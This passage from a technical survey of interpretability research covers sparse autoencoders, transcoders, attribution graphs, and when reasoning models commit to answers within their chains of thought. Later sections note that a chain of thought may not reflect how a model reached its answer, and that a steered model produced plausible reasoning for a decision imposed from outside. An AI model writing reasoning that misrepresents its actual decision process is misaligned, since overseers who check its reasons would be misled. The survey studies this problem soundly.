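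Despite its prior, a standard autoencoder can still give similar latents to neighbouring activations that are similar. But the loss doesn't reward this, and a small change in the activation can switch the code to a different set of latents.

### Rewarding similarity between neighbours

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the observation that the topic of a passage changes slowly while grammar changes from word to word. They reserve 20% of the latents for slow, high-level information and leave the other 80% for the rest. As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, the first group has to reconstruct the activation alone, and then both groups do so together. An extra *contrastive* term applies only to the high-level latents. If *z*(*t*) is the list of their strengths at token *t* and *s* is cosine similarity, each pair of adjacent tokens adds

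−log [ exp *s*(*z*(*t*), *z*(*t* − 1)) / Σ exp *s*(*z*(*t*), *z*′(*t* − 1)) ]

to the loss, where the sum runs over the previous tokens *z*′ of every pair in the batch, including the right one. A second term does the same with the roles of the two tokens reversed.

Suppose there are two pairs, and a token's similarity is 0.9 with its own neighbour and 0.1 with the other text. The loss is then 0.37. If the latents were identical for every token, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69. To lower the loss, the autoencoder therefore has to learn latents that stay similar within a text but differ between texts.

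The researchers trained autoencoders with 16,000 latents on Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B. They scored smoothness by the largest jump each latent makes between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower is smoother. The results for Gemma were:

| | Temporal | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness, all latents | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Smoothness, first 20% | 0.10 | 0.15 | – |
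| Smoothness, other 80% | 0.15 | 0.12 | – |
| Variance explained | 75% | 75% | 76% |

Training put slow latents in the first group and fast ones in the second, but the dictionary as a whole is hardly smoother than a standard one. Probes on its latents were better than probes on a standard dictionary's latents at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech.

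The distance between the paired tokens affects the latents' temporal resolution. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random earlier one in Pythia, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11 and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. A researcher can therefore make latents describe longer or shorter stretches of text by changing the training objective, without changing the language model.

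### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues' own method, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, splits each activation into two parts:

*x*(*t*) = *D z*(pred, *t*) + *D z*(new, *t*)

*D* is a shared dictionary of directions. An attention layer produces *z*(pred) as a weighted average of the codes for earlier tokens. A standard sparse encoder then encodes what is left as *z*(new), which is the only part that has to be sparse.

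Calling the first part "predictable" is slightly misleading, because the method uses the current activation as the query that decides how much weight each earlier token gets. The first part is what past tokens can supply once the current token is known, not a forecast that the model made beforehand.

On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, the same as a BatchTopK autoencoder. The two parts behave very differently:

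| | Predictable part | New part | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reconstruction's norm | 80.5% | 19.5% | – |
| Variance explained alone | 17% | 66% | 79% |
| Similarity to slow changes in activations | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Similarity to fast changes in activations | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The part of an activation that is predictable from context makes up most of its size, but the new part explains most of its variation. Standard autoencoders are biased towards capturing fast changes, which fits the complaint that many of their latents respond to single words or punctuation.

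In 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear event boundaries, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more alike when both belonged to the same event. Lubana and colleagues also tested sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. The similarity between the predictable codes for "The old" and "man" was almost the same as in an unambiguous version with "The sailors", while the codes of standard autoencoders differed sharply between the versions. They interpret this as a sign that the predictable part captures the right reading.

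The method's design may partly explain these results. An average over earlier tokens will resemble those tokens in both versions of the sentence, and the averages at neighbouring tokens cover mostly the same text. But averaging alone would not place the changes at event boundaries, so the story result is the more convincing of the two.

The split also depends on the layer. The researchers worked about halfway through each model. When they tried a layer 81% of the way through a Llama model, the new part came to account for most of the reconstruction. They suggest that late layers discard context that the next token doesn't need. But in some training runs the new part came to dominate suddenly for reasons related to the optimisation, so a single run does not establish where the boundary between old and new information lies.

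### What a first active token dates

When a latent first fires at token 11, the activation at that layer and token contains enough of the latent's direction for the encoder to detect it. Because of the causal mask, the information behind it must come from the first 11 tokens. The information was therefore available by token 11, but as with a probe's onset, attention may have copied in a result from an earlier position.

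The latent's inactivity before token 11 is harder to interpret. Another latent may have fired in its place because of absorption, or the information may have been in the reconstruction error. With TopK, a latent can also appear to turn on only because other latents weakened. Suppose *k* = 64 and a latent's value before the cut-off is 3.0 at both token 10 and token 11, while the 64th-highest value is 3.2 at token 10 and 2.9 at token 11. The latent is then off at token 10 and on at token 11, although its value before the cut-off has not changed. Plotting these values would reveal this.

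A latent's last active token is no more reliable as a sign of when the model stops representing something. Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, including a biology question, a letter by Darwin and an article about *Animal Farm*. Most of the high-level latents changed at the joins, but some kept firing into the next text. The researchers suggest that these latents persist because the model retains earlier context. The contrastive loss could also explain this, since it rewards latents for staying active. Comparing the latents with a probe on the raw activations would help to separate the two explanations.

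It is also hard to tell at which layer a property forms because each layer has its own dictionary. If a latent at layer 10 has no counterpart at layer 9, the model may have formed the property between them, or training at layer 9 may not have produced a latent for it. Separate runs on a single layer often share well under three-quarters of their latents, so one missing counterpart is weak evidence that the property formed between the layers. Matches between layers can also mislead. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same random seed, which probably makes the layers' latents look more alike than they would with different seeds.

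### Firing and use

A latent that fires shows only that a property is readable, with the encoder as the decoder in question. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher can remove the latent's contribution from the activation and let the run continue:

*x*′ = *x* − *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the latent's strength and *d*ᵢ is its direction. Subtracting *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ from the original activation leaves the reconstruction error in place, so any change in the output comes from this latent's contribution alone. That change is a total effect, so tracing which later latents carry it requires a graph of the connections between them.

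Amplifying a latent means adding more of *d*ᵢ. This shows whether the output responds to the direction at the chosen strength, which may be far higher than in normal text. The latent may not have been active at all in the original run, so the intervention can affect the output through a pathway the model was not using, as with the dormant directions in the previous section.

Bhalla and colleagues amplified 30 latents and had a language model grade whether the resulting text contained the concept and stayed coherent. Their high-level latents gave a better combination of the two than standard latents, which often made the model repeat a word at high strengths. This is useful for controlling a model, but it does not show that the latents caused the text in which they first fired. Lubana and colleagues ran one small causal test of their predictable codes, in which the model had to infer the layout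 of a nine-node graph from a random walk. Replacing one node's code with another's changed the predictions as expected for four of the nine nodes.

A stricter test also requires the output to stay the same when it should. Delisle and Tan took the 50 most important latents in each dictionary and selected five that could control whether a model preferred "is" or "are". They then copied in the values of these latents from a sentence whose subject had a different grammatical number. They counted a success only if the model switched verbs after this patch but not after a control patch from a sentence in which only another noun had changed.

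With the ordinary ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding latents aligned with the dominant direction raised it to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where massive activations had not distorted the ranking, the rate was 64–65% with or without the exclusion. In the first three models, the latents whose removal did the most damage were therefore poor candidates for the variable the model uses to choose its verb.

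## Attribution graphs built from learned features

An *attribution graph* estimates how latents affect one another and the output on a single prompt. Its nodes are latents at particular layers and tokens, and each edge gives one latent's contribution to another. Sparse autoencoders are awkward for this because they describe the activations between blocks, not how an MLP block changes them. The main line of work on these graphs therefore uses transcoders.

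### Transcoders

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input using an encoder, sparse latents and a decoder, as before. The latents replace the MLP's neurons, so tracing an effect from one latent to the next no longer requires approximating through thousands of nonlinear neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

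*a*(*l*) = JumpReLU(*W*(enc, *l*) *x*(*l*))

*ŷ*(*l*) = *W*(dec, 1 → *l*) *a*(1) + … + *W*(dec, *l* → *l*) *a*(*l*)

Here *x*(*l*) is the stream at layer *l*, *a*(*l*) lists the strengths of that layer's latents, and *ŷ*(*l*) is the reconstructed MLP output. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

*λ* Σ tanh(*c* ‖*d*ᵢ‖ *a*ᵢ)

The vector *d*ᵢ joins all of latent *i*'s decoder vectors end to end, and *λ* and *c* are constants the researcher sets. The largest versions had 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, 88 latents were active per token for the research model, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and 235 for Haiku, with an error of about 21.7%.

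### Building a graph for one prompt

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, whose errors build up from layer to layer. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that were easy for the original.

Ameisen and colleagues then adapt the replacement model to a specific prompt. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The error terms guarantee that the adapted model reproduces every activation and output exactly, so this match is not evidence that it works in the same way as the original model.

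With these values frozen, every direct route between two latents is linear. The edge from latent *s* to a later latent *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ Σ *d*ₛ(*l*) · *J*(*l*) *e*ₜ

where the sum runs over the layers from *s* up to the one before *t*. The vector *d*ₛ(*l*) is what *s* writes at layer *l* per unit of strength, and *e*ₜ is the encoder vector of *t*. The matrix *J*(*l*) combines all routes from one site to the other through attention heads and residual connections. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, gives an equivalent formula.

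For example, suppose *s* has strength 2 and its decoder vectors at two layers reach *t* only through a head that gives the earlier token 0.5 of its attention. If the two vectors, after passing through the head's matrices, have dot products of 1 and 2 with *t*'s encoder, the edge is 2 × 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 3. The sum of all the edges into *t*, including those from error terms, determines whether *t* fires.

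Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If *A* is the resulting matrix, then

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

gives the influence of each node on every other over paths of all lengths. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and all but about one in 500 edges. The thresholds are arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge. In one graph, the default setting kept 55 nodes and a more generous one kept 236, so a path that is missing from a pruned graph may still exist in the model.

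The last step is to group similar latents by hand, because large dictionaries split a concept into many narrower latents. Across twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", for example, no single latent fired every time.

### Parallel paths and how to test them

Yan's linear probes gave an onset layer for the whole sum at the last token. The graph for "36+59=" in Haiku adds to this by showing separate routes to the answer at that token. One route works with approximate sizes and feeds a latent for sums near 92. Another combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5", and together the routes give 95.

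When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" latents, the last-digit route weakened, the latents for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. This is good evidence that the routes are at least partly independent. If they are, the model does not add in a single layer. The exact digits are less reliable evidence. An answer of 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to 9, but by the same logic suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, and it gave 91.

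These interventions hold attention fixed and set the MLP outputs over a range of layers to precomputed values, so the direct effect of one latent on the next is almost certain to match its edge. They are more informative about whether the graph correctly predicts effects further along the path and on the output. In the 18-layer model, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first latent. However, when the adapted model and the original were disturbed in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and diverged considerably over further layers. Short stretches of a path are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

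### Why hops are not steps

A path's length in hops, or edges, looks like a count of the model's steps. However, a cross-layer latent can merge several steps into one. Suppose a model takes in three bits and computes *m* = max(0, *b*₁ + *b*₂ − 1) in layer 1, then *n* = max(0, *m* + *b*₃ − 1) in layer 2. The result *n* is 1 only if all three bits are 1, and the model needs *m* to compute it. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both layers with two latents that read only the original bits:

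| Layer 1 latent | Fires on | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, *b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ − 2) | (1, 1, 1) | *m* in layer 1 and *n* in layer 2 |
| max(0, *b*₁ + *b*₂ − *b*₃ − 1) | (1, 1, 0) | *m* in layer 1 |

The outputs are right for all eight inputs, but the graph for (1, 1, 1) is wrong about the number of steps and their depth. It goes straight from the bits to a latent that writes *n*, skipping *m*, and it places that latent in layer 1, although the model has no *n* until layer 2.

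The sparsity penalty favours this solution. If all decoder vectors have length 1 and the constants are 1, a transcoder that follows the model's steps has two active latents on (1, 1, 1), with a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. The penalty for the single latent that writes to both layers is tanh(√2) = 0.89. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this merging in a toy model with a known circuit. Its evidence from real language models is preliminary, but cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes led to sharply different accounts of the same behaviour there too.

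Per-layer transcoders, whose latents write only to their own layer, cannot skip layers in this way, but they can make a path too long. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven in the per-layer graph made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer graph reduced these to latents in layer 1. This simplification helps if the later layers only strengthen the same signal. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other across layers, and the cross-layer graph omitted this interaction.

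A transcoder can misrepresent a network's computation even within a single layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) tested transcoders on a network that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a latent for that whole input, although the network has no corresponding feature. Training the transcoder to match the network's derivatives as well as its outputs largely removed the problem. Olah describes these results as very preliminary.

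### What frozen attention leaves out

The graph treats attention weights as fixed, so an edge through an attention head shows what information the head moved but not why it attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that token because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph does not show this.

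In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further interventions showed that "correct answer" latents at the correct option are crucial, probably because they attract attention. A graph can therefore show that information moved from one token to another while omitting the computation that determined which information to move. ACC++, which traces the causes of attention, has nearly the opposite limitation.

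Paths also stop at error terms, which have no incoming edges. When one prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their case studies as successes from that quarter.

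### Planning a rhyme

One of these case studies examines when Haiku selects a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written this second line word by word and selected a rhyme only at the end.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "rabbit" and found an important group of latents at the line break before the second line. Latents for the sound of "it" fed latents for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These fed latents at the last position that promote the output "rabbit". A graph traced back from "like" contained the same "rabbit" latents, so they also seemed to influence the words leading up to the rhyme.

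To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and added a latent for "green" from another poem. They intervened on one token at a time and measured the probability of a different final word, which changed only when they intervened at the line break. In another test, suppressing the "rabbit" latents changed the middle of the line to a phrase that suited "habit".

They then added either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning site in 25 poems. The new line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, the line after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "light". One "rabbit" example in their table of successes ends in "hare", so the criterion for success may have been slightly loose.

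The evidence about token timing is strong for the carrot couplet. Because of the causal mask, the candidate words must have been available before the model generated any of the second line. The interventions show that the model used them, but not whether it had already settled on "rabbit", since "habit" was also active, or at which layer it chose.

How often Haiku plans its rhymes is less clear. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model sometimes does not plan or because the transcoder missed the relevant latents. The 70% figure measures how well an added word can redirect the line, not how often the model plans, and Ameisen and colleagues note that adding an inactive latent often requires a strength well above its normal range.

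### Latents near the cut-off

Attribution graphs usually include only the latents that were active in the original run. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tests what happens when an intervention changes which latents are active. Suppose the cut-off in a TopK autoencoder is 3.0 and a latent's score is 2.9. If an intervention elsewhere raises the score to 3.1 without changing the cut-off, the latent's activation jumps from 0 to 3.1, but a standard graph predicts no change because it leaves the latent out.

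Li used five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, each pair covering two adjacent layers of a small Pythia model. Setting one latent in the earlier layer to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. On average, the latents that became active or inactive accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in latent strengths.

Li's alternative, the *margin graph*, adds the predicted change to the score of every latent, including inactive ones, and then selects the top *k* again. On the main pair, from Pythia-70M, the median error in the predicted changes fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

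However, the margin graph was worse at predicting the model's output. On subject-verb agreement, its average error was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When latents enter or leave, the reconstruction changes more than the real activation does, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test kept that error fixed, so the excess remained. Much of the switching between latents therefore comes from how the autoencoder describes the activation, without an equally large change in the model itself.

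The cut-off also makes graphs differ between training runs. Li rewrote one run's graph using combinations of latents from another run, and recovered 85% of its squared size. Keeping only the latents that were active in the other run reduced the recovered share to 47%. Restoring the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cut-off reversed 73% of that drop.

These results don't transfer directly to the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues. Li tested no transcoders, and the problem was much smaller in a pair of ReLU autoencoders, where strengths rise smoothly from zero (errors of 0.075 for the standard graph and 0.022 for the margin graph). JumpReLU latents do jump at their thresholds, but they don't displace one another, because the number of active latents isn't fixed. In TopK graphs, at least, the absence of a latent at some layer or token is weak evidence unless its score was well below the cut-off.

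### Tracing what a probe reads

An attribution graph can end at the score of a linear probe instead of an output token. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace back from this score, *θ* · *x*(*l*), where *θ* is the probe's direction. The graph shows which latents make a concept readable by the probe on a given prompt, even if the model never expresses that concept in its output.

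They compared probe graphs with ordinary output graphs for the same prompts and ablated the latents that appeared in only one graph or in both. The table gives the results for two concepts in Gemma-2-2B.

| Latents removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
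| Only in the output graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The latents that feed the toxicity probe are largely separate from those that determine the next token, whereas the truthfulness score depends mostly on latents that the two graphs share. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only latents had almost no effect on the truthfulness score, so the separation is not equally clear in every case. The separation also follows partly from how the researchers chose the latents, since each group excludes everything important to the other target. A concept that does not affect the next token could still affect later ones, which this test did not measure.

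Palit and colleagues locate each concept at its "belief point", the layer where the average probe score on positive examples rises most from the previous layer. In Gemma, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. The measure may favour late layers, because the residual stream vector gets longer with depth in many models, which raises the score even if the vector's direction stays the same. Dividing each score by the length of the activation vector would show how much of the rise comes from the concept itself.

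## Timing decisions in generated text

The rhyme experiments locate a choice within one line of verse. Reasoning models write a much longer passage, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model settles on its answer early in that passage, the rest may have little to do with the result and could mislead anyone who reads it to check the model's reasons. *Commitment* is the point in generated text after which the model's answer no longer changes, according to a stated test. The definition has to include the test because two tests can place commitment at very different points in the same chain.

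### The tests and their assumptions

A probe at one position reads the activation at a single token, including whatever attention has copied in, while a probe over the whole prefix reads the activations at every token so far. In a common design, the whole-prefix probe learns a query vector *q*, gives each token's activation *h*ᵢ a weight proportional to exp(*q* · *h*ᵢ), and classifies the weighted average. This probe can find an answer encoded at an earlier token that attention has not yet copied forward. It can also combine information that the model itself never combined.

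Researchers can force a model to answer early without reading any activations. They cut the chain of thought after a given sentence, add the marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record what the model writes. A related test makes the same cut but records the probability of each answer, which can change even when the top answer stays the same. Both tests assume that an interrupted model gives the answer it was heading for.

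*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) describes a case where this assumption is doubtful. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether an assistant should join a group conversation or stay silent. With reasoning switched off, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning on. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the change therefore came from disrupting the reasoning format, which pushed the model towards its default of always speaking. The content of the reasoning also had a modest effect, since the first half of the real reasoning left decisions closer to those made after full reasoning than filler did.

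In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations and check whether the decision changes. It is the only one of these tests that intervenes on the activations, but researchers usually steer many tokens at once, so even if the decision changes, it is hard to tell when the model made it.

Resampling intervenes on the text. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues had a model continue many times from the same point in a reasoning chain, then compared the final answers that followed a given sentence with those that followed a sentence with a different meaning. If 90% of continuations reach the right answer with the original sentence and 40% with the alternative, the original sentence has a large effect on the answer. They found that a few sentences, typically ones that plan or backtrack, have an outsized influence. The method needs about 100 continuations per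 sentence, and it measures influence on the rest of the chain, which is not quite the same as commitment.

| Test | Temporal grain | What it measures | What can distort the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at one position | One token | Whether the final answer is readable there | Clues in the prompt, or an option the model is about to name |
| Probe over the whole prefix | All tokens up to a chosen one | Whether the answer is readable from them together | The probe may work out the answer itself |
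| Forced answer | Usually a sentence | What the model answers if stopped | Stopping may change how the model decides |
| Answer probabilities | A sentence or a token | How strongly the model prefers each answer | The wording of the answers and of the added phrase |
| Steering | Every token steered | Whether a direction can change the decision | The effect may arise at any steered token |
| Resampling | A sentence | How a sentence changes the spread of final answers | An answer can be predictable before the model works it out |

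### Commitment as a stable preference

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define commitment through the model's own probabilities, without a trained probe. For a yes-or-no question, let *S*(yes, *t*) be the logarithm of the total probability that the model would continue from token *t* with one of a fixed set of phrases meaning "yes". The preference at that token is

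*δ*(*t*) = *S*(yes, *t*) − *S*(no, *t*)

Both probabilities may be small, because the model is usually about to write something else. If they are 0.08 and 0.01, *δ* is ln 8, or about 2.1.

The *onset* is the first token at which a simple program can read the answer from the text. The *commitment time* is the earliest token before the onset at which the model prefers the answer it eventually gives, the size of *δ* is at least 2 (odds of about 88 to 12), and the preference does not switch again before the onset. The *lead* is the number of tokens between commitment and onset.

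Zhang and colleagues point out that, under greedy decoding, letting the model continue from each point and checking whether it reaches the same answer does not show when the model settled on that answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a continuation from any point on the path reproduces the rest of the path.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct was tested on short arithmetic questions with a fixed five-line answer. When the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, its preference for one answer began at token 43 on average, with an average lead of 17.4 tokens before it stated the answer. The average lead was similar with a reworded prompt (19.7) and with "affirmative" and "negative" as the answers (17.2). When the model had to say whether one pair of numbers had a larger sum than another, the preference began at token 36.6 on average, with an average lead of 31.1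 tokens. The preference tracked the model's eventual answer, whether or not it was correct. In eight of the comparison questions, the model settled early on a wrong answer.

The lead in the parity task is only limited evidence of early commitment. The template asks for two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and then the verdict. The median lead was 10 tokens, which by a rough count covers little more than the last two lines. In a typical run, then, the preference settled at about the point where the model had written the total or was about to write the parity. The comparison task gives better evidence, since the average commitment there came before the model could have written out both sums.

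A default leaning could produce a misleadingly early date. If a model favors "yes" by a wide margin before it has done any reasoning, every chain that ends in "yes" will seem decided from the first token. Reporting the lead separately for the two answers would reveal this. The dates can also be assigned only in retrospect. In the parity task, the preference switched an average of 4.3 times before it settled, so an observer partway through could not have known which switch was the last.

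Zhang and colleagues also steered the activations along a direction that predicted *δ*. The strongest steering moved *δ* by an average of 0.115, while the typical distance from a tie was 2.58. It reversed the preference at 1.6% of the tokens tested and changed none of the model's written answers. Researchers can therefore use the definition to date a preference over certain phrases precisely, but they cannot yet use it to control the answer.

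### A sharp boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to date commitment in longer chains. They gave problems in mathematics, logic and science to three open models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. After each sentence *i*, they forced an answer and recorded *p*ᵢ, the model's confidence in whichever answer it preferred. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest rise:

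*i** = the *i* that maximises *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

Confidence rose sharply, and in gpt-oss-20b the largest rise in a chain was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence always stayed above the midpoint between its level with no reasoning and its level with full reasoning. Gemma reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

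Before the boundary, some chains passed through confident answers that the model later dropped. These chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. After the boundary, the text often still included doubts and rechecks of earlier steps, but the forced answer hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps *epiphenomenal*, meaning they have little or no effect on the answer.

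Their choice of chains affects what the dates mean. They dropped every problem that the model solved without reasoning, and every chain that raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. The first filter excludes cases where the model already had the answer at the prompt, so the study can't show how common those are. The second keeps only chains with a large rise in confidence, though the rise need not come in a single sentence.

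A second experiment changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chain of thought on competition mathematics problems. In one condition, the researchers cut the chain at the boundary and altered numbers in what remained. In the other, they kept the whole chain and altered numbers only after the boundary.

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer, altered before the boundary | Same answer, altered after it |
|---|---|---|
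| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but heavy damage to the later text still changed the answer in 28% of runs. The comparison is also uneven, because the model could rely on the intact first part when the researchers altered the later numbers, but had no clean text that could correct the errors when they altered the earlier ones.

Another possible explanation for the sharpness is that models asked to answer from a finished chain often just read off the answer stated in it, as Garcia (2026) shows in *The Last Word Often Wins*. When Garcia corrupted the last third of worked solutions to school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 percentage points. The same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points when the solutions no longer stated the final answer. Given correct reasoning followed by a wrong stated answer,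 models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63–100% of cases, while a 32-billion-parameter model did so in about 1%.

If the boundary is often the sentence that first states the answer, the forced answer may jump there because the model can now copy the stated one. The effect should be weaker in the larger models that Scalena and colleagues tested, but Garcia still found it at 14 billion parameters. Measuring the distance between each boundary and where the answer first appears in the text would help settle whether copying explains the jump.

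Scalena and colleagues also trained a probe to find the boundary from activations at the ends of recent sentences. On gpt-oss-20b, it detected the boundary to within two sentences in 92% of chains from the dataset it was trained on, but at the exact sentence in only 27%. Stopping the model at the first detection kept 89% of its full accuracy and saved 39% of the reasoning tokens. This is good evidence that the activations distinguish settled from unsettled answers. It does not independently confirm where the boundary falls, because the probe was trained on labels from the forced answers.

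### Tool choices decoded before reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) argues that models decide much earlier. Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B received a request and a list of software tools, and had to choose whether to call one. A linear probe predicted this choice from the activation just before the first reasoning token. The researchers measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with a tool call scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

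The early probe scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the other. Accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was almost perfect by the end. The probe's decision before the reasoning matched its decision at the end more than 80% of the time, but changed in a minority of cases.

To test for a causal role, the researchers steered the models along the difference between the average activations for each choice. They report that this flipped 7–79% of decisions, depending on model and benchmark. At the strongest setting with reasoning on, the share ranged from 11% when they suppressed tool calls in GLM on one benchmark to 79% when they encouraged them on the other. Steering along an unrelated true-or-false direction of similar size flipped no decisions.

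The written reasoning often changed to fit the steering. When a user asked for a song and the only tool was a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it wrote reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. A model can therefore give plausible reasoning for a decision that an outside influence produced.

The steering experiment doesn't show when the model decides without steering. The steering direction came from activations before the reasoning, but it was still added while the model wrote, so it could have flipped decisions by changing the reasoning itself. Consistent with this, steering at the strongest setting changed 26–62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on, but only 18–29% with reasoning off, when there were fewer tokens to steer. Steering only the prompt would test more directly for an early decision.

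The probe's high score is also ambiguous, because a program that read only the prompt might predict the model's choice well, even if the model had not yet made it. The prompt lists the available tools, if any, and one benchmark combines requests that the tools fit with requests that they do not fit.

### Comparing a probe with the text alone

A *text-only baseline* measures this with a classifier trained on the prompt's words, like the word-count classifier in the earlier study of moral content. If the classifier scores about the same as the probe, the probe gives no evidence of a decision beyond what can be predicted from the prompt. Esakkiraja and colleagues do not include such a baseline in their main results.

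Mendi and Bent used one in their study of when an assistant should speak. A classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.631. Probes on Qwen3-8B's activations did hardly any better for most of the chain:

| Where the probe reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.976 |

They also probed a version of the model they had trained to decide without reasoning. At the prompt, the probe detected its decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 using the text alone. This makes the low early scores more convincing, because the same kind of probe can find a decision at the prompt when the model has made one there.

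In Mendi and Bent's full dataset, the moments that called for speaking and many of the silent ones came from different kinds of source, so a probe could separate the two by source without detecting a decision. To control for this, they ran the comparison within groups of similar conversations, and the early signal fell close to the baseline. The tool-calling benchmark that joins two sets of requests could have the same problem.

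The late date is approximate. The study had 196 examples, and it sampled nothing between 75% of the reasoning and its end, so the decision could form anywhere in the last quarter. The baseline also covers only the prompt. By the end of the reasoning, the model may have written that it ought to speak, and the probe may be detecting that sentence. A second baseline, trained on the reasoning text up to each point, would distinguish this explanation from a late decision. With full conversations instead of three-line extracts, the activations before the reasoning did contain a modest signal beyond the text.

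Garcia likewise reports that models commit to their final answers early in generation less than 5% of the time. This result is compatible with answers settling at a boundary in the middle of the chain.

The difference between the tool and conversation results may come largely from the tasks. Whether a listed tool fits a request is often clear from the prompt. Qwen3-8B's decisions about speaking were almost useless without reasoning, so there was no good decision for a probe to detect at the prompt. The evidence suggests that models don't commit to decisions at a single typical point, but the tool study lacks the baseline needed to judge how strongly it supports the claim that they decide before reasoning.

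### The option about to be written

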